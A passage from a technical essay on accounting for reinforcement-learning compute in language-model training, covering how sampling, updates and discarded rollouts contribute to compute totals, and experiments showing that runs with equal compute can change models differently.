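Epoch's error about the number of rollouts changes the total but not these shares, since every term scales with the number of tokens. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, while Epoch's assumptions imply 524 million. At Epoch's average rollout length, the run generated about 21 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of the 2 trillion in Epoch's estimate.

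The run trained on each rollout only once, so $k$ equals 1. The system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and divided them into 16 batches of 512. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, defines a training step as a single policy update, so each round of sampling supplied 16 updates. This could be mistaken for repeated training on the same rollouts, but each update used a different batch.

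### Converting operations to GPU-time

If sampling performs a share $s$ of the operations, at a utilisation of $u_s$, and the remaining operations run at a utilisation of $u_t$, then sampling's share of GPU-time is

$$\frac{s/u_s}{s/u_s+(1-s)/u_t}$$

If the chips run at 5% of their peak while sampling and 40% while training, and $s$ is 25%, sampling takes 73% of the GPU-time. For a given $s$, this percentage depends only on the ratio of training utilisation to sampling utilisation, which is eight here. With $s$ still at 25%, sampling takes more than half the time whenever its utilisation is less than a third of training's.

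The formula also works backwards. For the measured time shares, it gives the ratio that would reconcile them with a 25% share of operations:

| Measurement | Sampling's share of time | Implied ratio of training to sampling utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 32B maths model, 16,000-token limit | 91% | 30 |
| He and colleagues, 32B code model, 16,000-token limit | 84% | 16 |
| He and colleagues, limit of 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% | Over 57 |
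| Zhang and colleagues, 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% | Up to 7 |
| Gholipour and colleagues, shorter answers | 49% | 3 |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | 58% | 4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 1.5B model | At least 50% | At least 3 |

These ratios are rough because they count waiting during the sampling phase as low utilisation and all the remaining time as updates. Discarded rollouts would make the true ratio smaller, because sampling would then account for more than 25% of the operations.

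Chen and colleagues' Qwen run provides figures to replace the illustrative utilisations. It used 192 GPUs for sampling and 64 for training, and the trainer ran at 10.5% of peak. If 60% of the sampled tokens were wasted, the sampling GPUs generated 2.5 tokens for every one the trainer used. They therefore did 5N operations for every 6N in training, which puts sampling utilisation at about 3% of the same peak. Both utilisations are well below the illustrative ones, and their ratio is about 3.6 instead of eight. Rollouts used most of the compute in this run if it is measured in GPUs (75%), but not if it is measured in operations (about 45%).

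R1-Zero's utilisation was lower still. At peak speed, its 101,000 GPU-hours could have supplied about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the average rollout was 4,000 tokens long, the run processed 21 billion tokens. At 12 FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.7% of the peak. If the average was 10,000 tokens, utilisation was about 4%. Epoch had dismissed utilisation of around 5% as unrealistic. The RL phase took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining but probably only 0.3% to 0.7% as many FLOP.

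We can guess how R1-Zero's training time was split between sampling and everything else. OSS Report's *DeepSeek R1*, a secondary source, puts the run at about 198 hours on 512 chips, which agrees with DeepSeek's total. At 16 updates per round, the run had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. The stages alternated, and the system unloaded each model from the GPUs before the next stage began. Epoch notes that DeepSeek serves R1 to users at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a rollout that reached the length limit would have taken 11 minutes during the first 8,200 steps, when the limit was 32,768 tokens, and 22 minutes after DeepSeek doubled it.

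If every round contained at least one such rollout, sampling took about 143 of the 198 hours, or 72%. The true share could be lower, because rollouts were short early in the run and DeepSeek used a faster decoding method to shorten the wait for the longest ones. It could also be higher if the training system generated tokens more slowly than the public service.

Dollar costs are usually calculated from GPU-time. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train. This figure is DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, so an hour of sampling costs as much as an hour of training, even though the chips perform far fewer operations while sampling.

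Lower-precision numbers can change sampling's share of GPU-time without changing the number of operations. For example, Nvidia used 8-bit sampling for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, according to Epoch AI. An 8-bit weight takes half as long to fetch from memory as a 16-bit one. If this halved the sampling time in the illustrative case above, its share would fall from 73% to 57%.

By operation count, training on a token takes about three times as much compute as sampling it, or about twice as much in Zhai and Wang's own run, which used LoRA. Zhai and Wang put the ratio at roughly 50, because gradients require memory for intermediate values and attention grows with the square of the length. Storing intermediate values takes few operations, though, and the total compute for attention over a rollout grows with the square of its length in sampling too.

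The figure of 50 can't be a ratio of time per token either. If sampling took 95% of the time and a training token took 50 times as long as a sampled one, the trainer could have processed only about one token for every 950 sampled. But about 40% of the rollouts in the paper's ordinary training batches had zero advantage, roughly the same proportion as in the sampled groups, which suggests that the trainer used most of the generated rollouts. The figure is therefore not a reliable basis for estimating update compute.

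### Asynchronous training and agent tasks

Asynchronous systems sample and update at the same time, usually on separate machines. Both activities can run throughout training, so elapsed time can't be meaningfully divided between them. GPU-time still can, but each activity's share depends on how many machines the developer assigns to each, including any that sit idle.

Sampling's share of operations can also rise. AReaL, a fully asynchronous system, interrupts unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive. Before continuing a rollout, it has to recompute the cache for all the text so far, because the existing cache came from the old weights. With two evenly spaced interruptions, it reprocesses a third of the rollout and then two-thirds, which adds as many operations as the original sampling. If the trainer uses every token once, sampling's share of the FLOP rises from 25% to 40%. The increase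 in time is proportionally smaller because the system can reprocess existing text in parallel. AReaL also discards rollouts that have become too old, which raises $d$.

Speculative decoding lowers sampling's share of time but raises its share of operations. A low-compute method guesses several tokens ahead, and the model checks all the guesses in one forward pass, so it fetches its weights once for several tokens. He et al. take the guesses from earlier rollouts on the same problem, having found that 75% to 95% of the tokens were reusable. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times faster. But the model also performs operations on guesses it then rejects. If it rejected a quarter of them, each token it kept would take about 2.7N operations to sample instead of 2N, and sampling's share of operations would rise to about 31%.

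Scheduling can reduce GPU time without changing the operations performed. Zhang and colleagues group rollouts of similar length so that fewer GPUs wait for a long one. Their method cut idle capacity from 74% to under 6%. A developer who adopted it could report far fewer GPU-hours for the same number of sampled and trained tokens.

When Gholipour and colleagues count the resources an agent's rollout uses, they include the tokens the model writes, the repeated processing of a growing context, and the time spent waiting for tools. Waiting takes up GPU-time but adds no operations. Repeated processing adds a number of operations that depends on whether the system keeps its cache between turns.

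If an agent acts for 30 turns of equal length, sampling's share of the compute depends on whether the system keeps the cache. If it does, it processes each part of the transcript once, and the 25% share still holds. If it deletes the cache and rereads the transcript so far at every turn, it processes 15.5 times as many tokens as the finished transcript contains. That takes about 31N operations per token of the finished transcript, compared with 6N for a trainer that goes through it once. Sampling would then account for 84% of the operations, even if the trainer discarded nothing.

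Agents also read text that they didn't write, such as search results and error messages. Both the sampling machines and the trainer have to process this text, even if the update rewards only the model's own tokens. If the cache is kept, the text adds compute to sampling and to the update in the usual ratio of 2N to 6N. An estimate based only on the number of generated tokens, like Epoch's for R1, would therefore leave out some of the compute for both in an agent run.

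## Do rollouts that are never trained on still shape the model?

Rollouts that are never trained on can still change what a model learns, because the training program uses their scores to choose which other rollouts to train on and how heavily to weight them. A compute total that omits them therefore understates their effect, but counting them in full overstates it, because extra sampling improves the direction of an update much more than it increases the distance the weights move.

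### What can happen to a rollout

If $s_i$ stands for the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the tokens of rollout $i$, the GRPO update described earlier shortens to

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{A}_i\,s_i$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts in the batch. A rollout with a non-zero advantage adds its own term. In the earlier example of eight rollouts with two successes, each success has a weight of 1.73/8, or about 0.22, and each failure about −0.07.

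A group whose rollouts all get the same score adds nothing to the sum, but its rollouts still count towards $N$. Zhai and Wang point out that this shrinks the gradient from the rest of the batch. If 40% of the rollouts have zero advantage, the gradient is 60% as long as it would be without them. Such groups can come from problems that are too hard or too easy. Of 100 groups that Zhai and Wang sampled on household tasks, 25 had only failed rollouts and 14 had only successful ones.

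The program may also remove rollouts before it forms the batch. These add nothing to the sum or to $N$, but they can still affect the advantages of the rollouts that remain. Suppose the program keeps the two successes from the example and only two of the six failures. If it computes the mean reward from all eight rollouts, the mean is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. If it uses only the four it kept, the mean is 0.5, so each success is 0.5 above it and each failure 0.5 below. Including the four removed failures in the mean therefore raises the weight of each success by half and halves the penalty on each remaining failure. (These figures leave out the division by the standard deviation.) *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) computes the mean from all the rollouts, while *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) uses only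 the ones it keeps.

Some rollouts go partly or wholly unused because they are too old. If a rollout came from earlier weights, the trainer multiplies each token's term by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours, clipping removes the token's term. Asynchronous systems may drop the whole rollout if it is too old. Long rollouts take longer to generate and so are more likely to become too old. Dropping rollouts by age therefore probably favours short answers, even though length is not a criterion.

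Developers also save rollouts as examples for later supervised training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on the best of several sampled answers. In the formula, the chosen answer has a weight of 1 in the later training and the rejected ones 0. If that training produces a different model, the sampling may count toward one model's compute total while the resulting parameter changes are in the other model.

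Sampling can affect a run before it starts. Xiong and colleagues drew 16 answers to each candidate problem from the base model. They discarded problems for which none of the 16 was correct and those with an average reward above 0.375. The model never trained on these answers, but they determined which problems it saw during the run.

### What extra sampling adds

Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. A group of 8 rollouts contains at least one success about 8% of the time ($1-0.99^8$), and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. Without a success, the model learns nothing from the problem. Sampling until the first success takes 100 rollouts on average. Even at a success rate of 10%, a group of eight fails completely 43% of the time. (Xiong and colleagues give this as 19%, which is an arithmetic slip.)

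A model can solve many of the problems that it fails on every attempt in a small group of rollouts. Xiong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of maths problems in a single attempt, but 81.3% with 256 attempts at each. Rare failures on easy problems also show up in large groups. In the same test, apparently for a version of the model after 400 steps of RL, 35.3% of problems had only correct answers in groups of four, compared with 10.2% in groups of 256.

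But the weight of successes grows more slowly than the number of rollouts. In GRPO, the successes in a group have a combined weight of $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the group that succeeded. For the 1% problem, this averages about 0.026 in groups of 8 and 0.067 in groups of 64, so eight times as many rollouts give successes about 2.6 times the weight. The average cannot exceed 0.1, however large the group. A developer can also increase the weight without generating more rollouts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes a change of fewer than 30 lines of code that amplifies the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems.

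Extra sampling also lets the trainer be more selective. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ rollouts and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept rollouts follow a different distribution from the model's own, and the KL divergence between the two is at most

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is about 1.2 nats for $n=8$ and 3.2 nats for $n=64$. (A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) Each doubling of $n$ adds at most 0.7 nats, so selection pressure grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

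Researchers had often treated this formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In one of their examples, a model gives two answers with equal probability, and one is right. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples the model draws, because selection can at most eliminate the wrong answer. With any pass-or-fail check, the limit is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the success rate. For the 1% problem, the limit is 4.6 nats, but best-of-8 sampling reaches only 0.09 and best-of-64 sampling 1.5.

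The bound applies to one round of selection, but training repeats selection many times. In Beirami and colleagues' formula, best-of-n sampling raises the cumulative distribution of scores to the $n$th power. If training made a model reproduce its best-of-8 distribution exactly, a second round of best-of-8 sampling would give the original model's best-of-64 distribution, using 16 samples per problem instead of 64. Ten rounds would use 80 samples and match the best of about a billion. Real updates move the model only a small part of the way in each round, but the example shows why more updates can change a model more than larger groups can.

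Finally, extra sampling reduces noise. The gradient is estimated from a random sample of rollouts, and its error falls with the square root of their number, so going from groups of 8 to groups of 64 cuts the noise by a factor of about 2.8. If most of a gradient is noise, averaging over more rollouts makes it shorter, but a larger share of it points in a direction that raises the success rate.

### Why the weights do not move in proportion to sampling

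The gradient's length does not grow with the number of rollouts, because the formula divides by $N$. For pass-or-fail rewards without a KL penalty, Jiang and colleagues prove that the gradient from a group has length at most $M\sigma$, however many rollouts the group contains. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $M$ limits how quickly a rollout's probability can change as the weights change.

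The optimiser then rescales the gradient. Most of the runs in this section use AdamW, which divides the recent average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so multiplying every gradient by ten would leave the steps almost unchanged. Each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with a learning rate of one millionth. At that rate, a thousand updates can move a weight by about 0.001 if they all push it the same way, whether the run samples 8 rollouts per problem or 64.

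Zhai and Wang overlook this rescaling when they explain their results. When they removed some of the groups with zero advantage, the average gradient became 1.16 times as long, close to the 1.20 they had predicted from the smaller $N$. They concluded that the weights moved about 16% further per step and that this probably explained a small gain in success rate. But they trained with AdamW, which would cancel out a uniform increase in gradient length, and they measured the gradient, not how far the weights moved.

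The clip also limits how much the policy can change in each round of sampling. Yu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.01. Under the usual setting, the trainer stops raising the probability at 0.012 until it has rollouts from the updated policy. Reaching 0.9 would take about 25 rounds, however many rollouts each round contained. They loosened the upper limit, which would reduce this to about 19 rounds. Updates for other tokens can still push the probability past the limit. The clip applied in their run, which made 16 updates per round.

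Sampling still has some effect on how far the weights move. A thousand steps in random directions take a weight about as far as 32 steps in the same direction. Larger groups reduce noise, so successive steps point in more similar directions and the weights may end up further from where they started. A developer can also use extra rollouts for more updates instead of larger groups, and then the limit on distance rises in proportion to sampling. The total number of rollouts is not enough to tell which the developer did.

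### Experiments that train on only part of the sample

Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters which rollouts a run drops. In their main set-up, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths, sampling 64 rollouts per problem and training on 16. Dropping the other 48 at random gives the same expected update as sampling only 16, so the dropped rollouts have no influence on the expected update. Their method instead keeps the 16 whose rewards vary most. With pass-or-fail rewards, this means eight successes and eight failures, or as close to that as the group allows.

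Suppose only two of the 64 rollouts succeed. This method always keeps both, along with 14 failures, whereas a random 16 would contain neither success 56% of the time. Dropping the other 48 rollouts nearly doubles each success's weight in the group's average, from about 0.09 to about 0.17.

Xu and colleagues compared four rules that each dropped 75% of the rollouts. Keeping the rollouts with the most varied rewards gave better accuracy throughout training than keeping a random sample, the highest-scoring rollouts, or an even spread of scores. Keeping only the highest-scoring rollouts can harm training, because the model then has no failures to learn from.

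Across six set-ups with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the method reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster in wall-clock time. In the main set-up, both runs trained on 16 rollouts and so used the same compute for updates, but the new method sampled more rollouts and learned faster. In two other set-ups, both runs sampled 512 rollouts and only the ordinary run trained on all of them, so some of the speed-up there came from updates that used less compute. Results were best with around 64 sampled rollouts per problem and got worse beyond 128, partly because sampling took longer.

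Xiong and colleagues also kept the size of the update fixed while they increased sampling. Their best method samples up to 32 rollouts per problem, stopping early once it has enough right and wrong answers, and trains on four, ideally two of each. It sampled about 8 to 10 rollouts per problem on average, so at least half were left out of training. With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on maths benchmarks was 47.6%, compared with 45.3% for an ordinary run that sampled four rollouts per problem and trained on all of them. An ordinary run with 16 reached 47.3%, so most of the benefit of larger groups was available without training on the extra rollouts.

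The gains for three other models were between 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points. Extra sampling may not explain all of them, because the method also weights problems differently from GRPO. Each training step also took longer, by a factor of 2.8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Yu and colleagues instead filter out whole groups. Their system keeps sampling new problems until it has a full batch of groups with both right and wrong answers. They added this filter last, after several other changes to GRPO, and it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The discarded groups had zero advantage and would have added nothing to the gradient, so the improvement came from the groups that replaced them. But the system identified the problems the model could currently learn from by sampling all the groups,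 including the ones it discarded.

Other tests of such filters found less benefit. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, Yu and colleagues' method raised accuracy only from 45.3% to 45.9%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that filtering required more sampling and improved the quantity the trainer was maximising, but not accuracy on the task. However, its explanation describes a filter that can remove every correct answer to a problem and leave only wrong ones to compare. Yu and colleagues' filter keeps or drops whole groups, so the paper may have tested a different method.

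A filter affects what the model learns even when it works as intended. Xiong and colleagues object that Yu and colleagues' filter tends to discard the hardest problems, because a small group of rollouts rarely includes a success on them. Training then concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Yu and colleagues also found that leaving unfinished rollouts out of the loss, instead of penalizing them for reaching the length limit, raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%. The model generated those rollouts in both cases, and the gain came from no longer training it to treat their reasoning as wrong.

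Two methods from 2026 try to avoid generating uninformative rollouts. Zhai and Wang's program pauses each group of eight rollouts after 10 of 30 turns and compares the actions so far. If they are nearly identical, it stops the group and drops it. Over 60 rounds of training, this removed an average of 106 out of 600 groups, or 18%, and cut training time by 10.7%. Success on unseen tasks was 44.0%, compared with 41.5% without the method, but with only four runs of each, the difference could be chance. In a separate check, Zhai and Wang let the same tasks run to the end. Of the 20 groups that the program would have stopped, 19 had zero advantage, so those rollouts added almost nothing.

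Jiang and colleagues start with two rollouts for every problem. The half of the problems with the most varied rewards get four more, half of those get another eight, and half of those another 16. This averages eight per problem, the same as in the ordinary run, but an eighth of the problems get 30. The trainer uses every rollout, although about 20% have no effect. GRPO needed 2.3 times as many rollouts to reach a target maths accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 1.5 times as many to reach its final coding score with an 8-billion-parameter model. The first few rollouts help here mainly by identifying which problems to sample further.

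Jiang and colleagues also tested Xu and colleagues' method with 32 rollouts per problem. It needed 5.3 times as many rollouts as Jiang and colleagues' own method to reach the same accuracy, and took about four times as long. This does not necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues' speed-up over GRPO, because their tests limited rollouts to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and updates were often the bottleneck. Generating rollouts and then discarding them is less worthwhile when the answers are long and sampling takes most of the time.

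| Experiment | What the trainer left out | Share left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, main set-up | Rollouts that added least to the variation in rewards | 75% | At least 1.7 times faster to GRPO's best accuracy |
| Xiong and colleagues, 1.5B model | Rollouts beyond a balanced group of four | About 50–60% | 47.6%, against 45.3% with four sampled |
| Yu and colleagues, 32B model | Groups with all right or all wrong answers | Varied during training | AIME score rose from 42% to 50% |
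| Zhai and Wang, 7B model | Groups with nearly identical early actions | 18% of groups | 10.7% less time; no clear change in success |
| Jiang and colleagues, 3B model | Nothing, but most problems got few rollouts | 0% | Target accuracy with 2.3 times fewer rollouts |

### How much should an untrained rollout count?

Rollouts that are never trained on still shape the model when the program uses their scores to decide what the model trains on. In Xiong and colleagues' test, the model trained on four rollouts per problem with or without extra sampling, and accuracy differed by up to 2.3 percentage points. Rollouts that the program drops at random don't shape the model in this way, because a run that never sampled them would have the same expected updates. Groups with zero advantage that stay in the batch have little effect, because they mainly shrink a gradient that the optimiser then rescales.

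Giving full weight to rollouts that are never trained on overstates their influence. A run that samples 64 rollouts per problem and trains on 16 would be credited with four times the sampling influence of a run that samples only 16. Yet the best-of-n bound is only 1.7 times as large, at 3.2 nats instead of 1.8, and the learning rate and number of updates limit the movement of the weights equally in both runs.

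The value of an extra rollout depends on the problem's difficulty, so no fixed discount would correct this. If the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight rollouts contain both right and wrong answers, and adding 56 more mostly reduces noise. If it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, the extra 56 are often the only reason it learns anything from the problem.

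## Do runs with equal compute totals change a model equally?

Runs with the same compute total can produce models that differ in accuracy, in which problems they solve, and in how well they do on tasks outside the training data. Researchers have tested this by holding the total fixed and changing how a run uses it. Nearly all of these experiments measure performance on maths problems, which is only one of the ways RL can influence a model. But if equal totals lead to unequal performance, the total can't be a precise measure of how much RL changed a model.

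### Sampling, updates and scoring

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the compute of an RL run into search (sampling rollouts), learning (updating the policy) and reward evaluation, and describes each run by its update fraction. Wilhelm and Kao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using GRPO and LoRA. Every run sampled two rollouts per problem, each with at most 2,048 tokens.

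Larger models got fewer updates so that the compute total stayed fixed across model sizes. At the largest of the three budgets, with the smallest LoRA matrices, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 140 updates, the 3-billion one 70 and the 7-billion one 30. These three runs have about the same total, but the largest model was updated only about a fifth as many times as the smallest.

Wilhelm and Kao then compared five reward systems on the 3-billion-parameter model, in 135 runs. Three used rules. One checked only the final answer, one also rewarded correct formatting, and one gave partial credit for close answers. The fourth system approximated the step-by-step scoring of a process reward model, and the fifth used a real one with 7 billion parameters. The best observed update fraction was about 0.72 with all three rule-based rewards and about 0.44 to 0.45 with the other two.

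The reported optima are close to what the accounting formula gives for any run of this design, because the design left the update fraction little room to vary. Every run used two rollouts per problem, so the numbers of sampled and trained tokens rise together. Wilhelm and Kao count a LoRA update as slightly more than 85% of a full one. On the usual assumption of 2N FLOP per token for sampling and 6N for a full update, the LoRA update takes about 5.1N, and the update fraction is 5.1/7.1, or 0.72, however long the run lasts. Scoring every token with a 7-billion-parameter model adds about 4.7N when the policy has 3 billion parameters, which lowers the fraction to about 0.43.

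The lower fraction reflects the compute used to run the second model, and Wilhelm and Kao warn that it doesn't mean process reward models need less learning. A run with an update fraction of 0.44 uses about 40% less compute on updates than a run with the same total and a fraction of 0.72, so the totals alone don't show how much compute went to updates.

The best setting also depended on the evaluation. Wilhelm and Kao tested saved models on 250 problems from each of two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. A high-update setting had or tied for the best accuracy under all five reward systems. A separate judge scored the quality of the reasoning under three reward systems, and a medium setting did best under all three. With the real process reward model, for example, the medium setting scored 0.761 and the other two scored 0.743 and 0.746.

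The differences are small, and some are probably noise. The best accuracy under each reward system was between 69.8% and 71.4%. With 500 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points, which is larger than that whole range. In the experiments across model sizes, Wilhelm and Kao tried to predict a run's reward from its update fraction. On average, predicting the mean reward for each budget gave a smaller error than any of the curves they fitted. They attribute this to noise and to model size and LoRA size changing along with the fraction.

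The study also covers only one model family, one RL algorithm and one subject, with few repeat runs. Two rollouts per problem is far fewer than the usual 8 or 16. If the reward is pass or fail, a pair provides a signal only when one rollout passes and the other fails, which happens at most half the time. The budget labels suggest totals of 1.1 to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, several hundred thousand times less than R1-Zero's RL probably took.

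Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers report total FLOP, the separate FLOP for rollouts, updates and reward evaluation, and the resulting update fraction. Two developers can report the same total when one spent most of it on updates and the other spent more than half of it on sampling and scoring. This is a reason to report the breakdown even if neither 0.72 nor 0.44 is the best value.

### Many small updates or a few large ones

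Runs can also divide the same rollouts among different numbers of updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the sampling compute of a run as

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in a batch, $n$ the number of rollouts per problem and $M$ the number of updates. They measure $C$ in rollouts. Because their main runs trained on every rollout, update compute rose in proportion to sampling compute, and the choice was between many small updates and a few large ones.

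If two runs use 32 problems per batch and the same total number of rollouts, a run with 8 rollouts per problem makes 64 times as many updates as a run with 512. Cheng, Xie and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so each update in the 512-rollout run could move a weight about eight times as far as an update in the 8-rollout run. The 8-rollout run could still move a weight up to eight times as far in total, if all its updates moved the weight in the same direction.

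The experiments covered group sizes from 8 to 2,048 and used about 120,000 GPU-hours in all. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either an easy or a hard set of maths problems. The model initially solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the hard ones at most about 6% of the time.

The best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. Small groups improved faster at first but plateaued sooner than large ones. On the easy problems, groups of 512 were best at the largest budgets, and larger groups, up to 2,048, did no better. On the hard problems, the best size levelled off earlier. Cheng, Xie and colleagues explain that very large groups use many rollouts on problems the model still can't solve, when the run could have made more updates on problems it sometimes solves.

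The point at which larger groups stop helping differs a lot between models and problem sets. The table combines results from the paper with figures from the web version by Cheng, Xie and colleagues:

| Model | Training problems | Best group size at large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6,000 easy | 512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 500 easy | 256 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 hard | 128 |
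| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Easy for that model | 64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | Easy for that model | 16 |

A simple theory predicts that more updates should be better than larger groups. For a model that learns a single problem, the remaining error after $t$ updates is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{A}{n\,t}+\frac{B}{t}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. More rollouts per update reduce only the first term, while more updates reduce both. Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the opposite result in their experiments to interference between problems. An update that helps the model with one problem can make it worse at another, and larger groups spread the progress more evenly.

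One experiment compared runs with the same number of rollouts. On the easy set, sampling 8 rollouts per problem for 16 passes through the problems uses as many rollouts as sampling 128 per problem for one pass. After the run with small groups, the model almost always solved many of the problems and almost never solved others, even though it had initially solved all of them at least 30% of the time. Success rates were more even after the run with large groups. On the hard set, large groups left fewer problems with no successes, while small groups made the model more reliable on the problems it could already solve.

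The two runs therefore produced models with different abilities from the same compute total. Which model RL changed more depends on the measure. On hard problems, the best group size was larger for raising the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts than for raising the share solved all four times, while on easy problems the reverse was true.

One further test separates sampling from training. With 128 problems per batch, Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared a run that sampled and trained on 64 rollouts per problem with one that sampled 256, used all of them to calculate the average reward, and trained on a random 64. The two did about equally well. By the usual FLOP rules, the second run takes 75% more operations per update. A third run, which trained on all 256, did better than both. (The web version described the second run as slightly better than the first, but the later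 paper calls the benefit negligible.)

This fits the earlier finding that extra rollouts help when the program uses their scores to choose what to train on, since here the program chose at random. Two runs with the same number of updates and trained rollouts can therefore have similar results despite very different sampling totals, or different results despite similar totals.

Some changes in how a run divides its rollouts make little difference. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per problem. They kept the total batch size fixed, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems. Performance followed almost the same curve each time. Their range of rollouts per problem was much narrower than the one in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, and they note that clearer differences might appear with batches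 of 2,000 or more.

### The same GPU-hours with a different recipe

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with RL compute. For most experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They fitted each run's average success rate $R$ to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

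Here $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. (These $A$ and $B$ are unrelated to the constants in the previous formula.)

The ceiling depended on details that a compute total leaves out. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Sampling and training use different software, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same token and distort the ratio that weights that token's update. Changing the loss function also raised the ceiling substantially. By comparison, the ceiling varied by at most 0.015 across three repeat runs of the same recipe.

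The effect of a setting also depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs had similar ceilings and differed mainly in how quickly they approached them. Removing the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the calculation had mattered a lot before. The calculation still helped a larger model, Llama 4 Scout.

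The ranking of two training recipes can reverse as the compute budget grows. Allowing rollouts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the level at which performance plateaued, and larger batches had the same effect. The run with short rollouts would therefore appear to have influenced the model more at a small budget but less at a large one.

Model size also matters. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. With equal compute totals, Scout would therefore perform much better than the smaller model.

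Some of the differences in these experiments arise because Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, which include idle time. One of their most efficient choices, streaming new weights to the sampling machines, reduces that time. But less idle time can't explain the higher ceilings, because a ceiling is the level a run approaches however much compute it uses.

### How much does ten times more compute add?

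Even within one recipe, performance doesn't rise in proportion to total compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve with a steepness of 1.70 and a ceiling of 0.645 to their longest run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. On a curve of that steepness, a run has made 50% of its possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 76% at twice that compute, 91% at four times and 97% at eight times, so the last doubling adds only 6% of the possible gain.

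The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that 10,000 times more RL compute improves a reasoning model's score about as much as 100 times more inference compute, which is the compute the model uses when it answers. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of each kind of compute, it rises half as steeply for RL, since 10,000 is 100 squared. A tenfold increase in RL compute, like the one OpenAI reported between o1 and o3, would then improve the score about as much as 3.2 times more inference compute.

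Published results on RL scaling suggest that Ord's ratio may not be fixed. Khatri and colleagues found that the training recipe changes both how fast performance rises and where it levels off, so a slope measured on one company's models may not apply to another's. Their curves also flatten at high compute. Near the ceiling, no amount of extra RL would match a hundredfold increase in inference if the model could still benefit from longer answers. In the steep middle of the curve, RL would compare much better than Ord's ratio implies.

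A developer pays for RL once but for inference every time the model answers, so RL can be cheaper for improving a heavily used model even if it needs far more compute for the same gain. RL can also change how much a model benefits from longer answers, which makes it hard to separate the gains due to RL from those due to inference. Ord's estimate is therefore more useful as evidence that RL compute totals overstate performance gains than as a conversion rate between RL and inference compute.

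In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-shaped curve and the straight line to the first 200 updates of two runs with Qwen3-14B-Base, then continued the runs to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 updates. After that, the run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on maths and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. A developer who sees only the early part of a run may be unable to tell how much effect additional compute will have.

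### When a total can still rank runs

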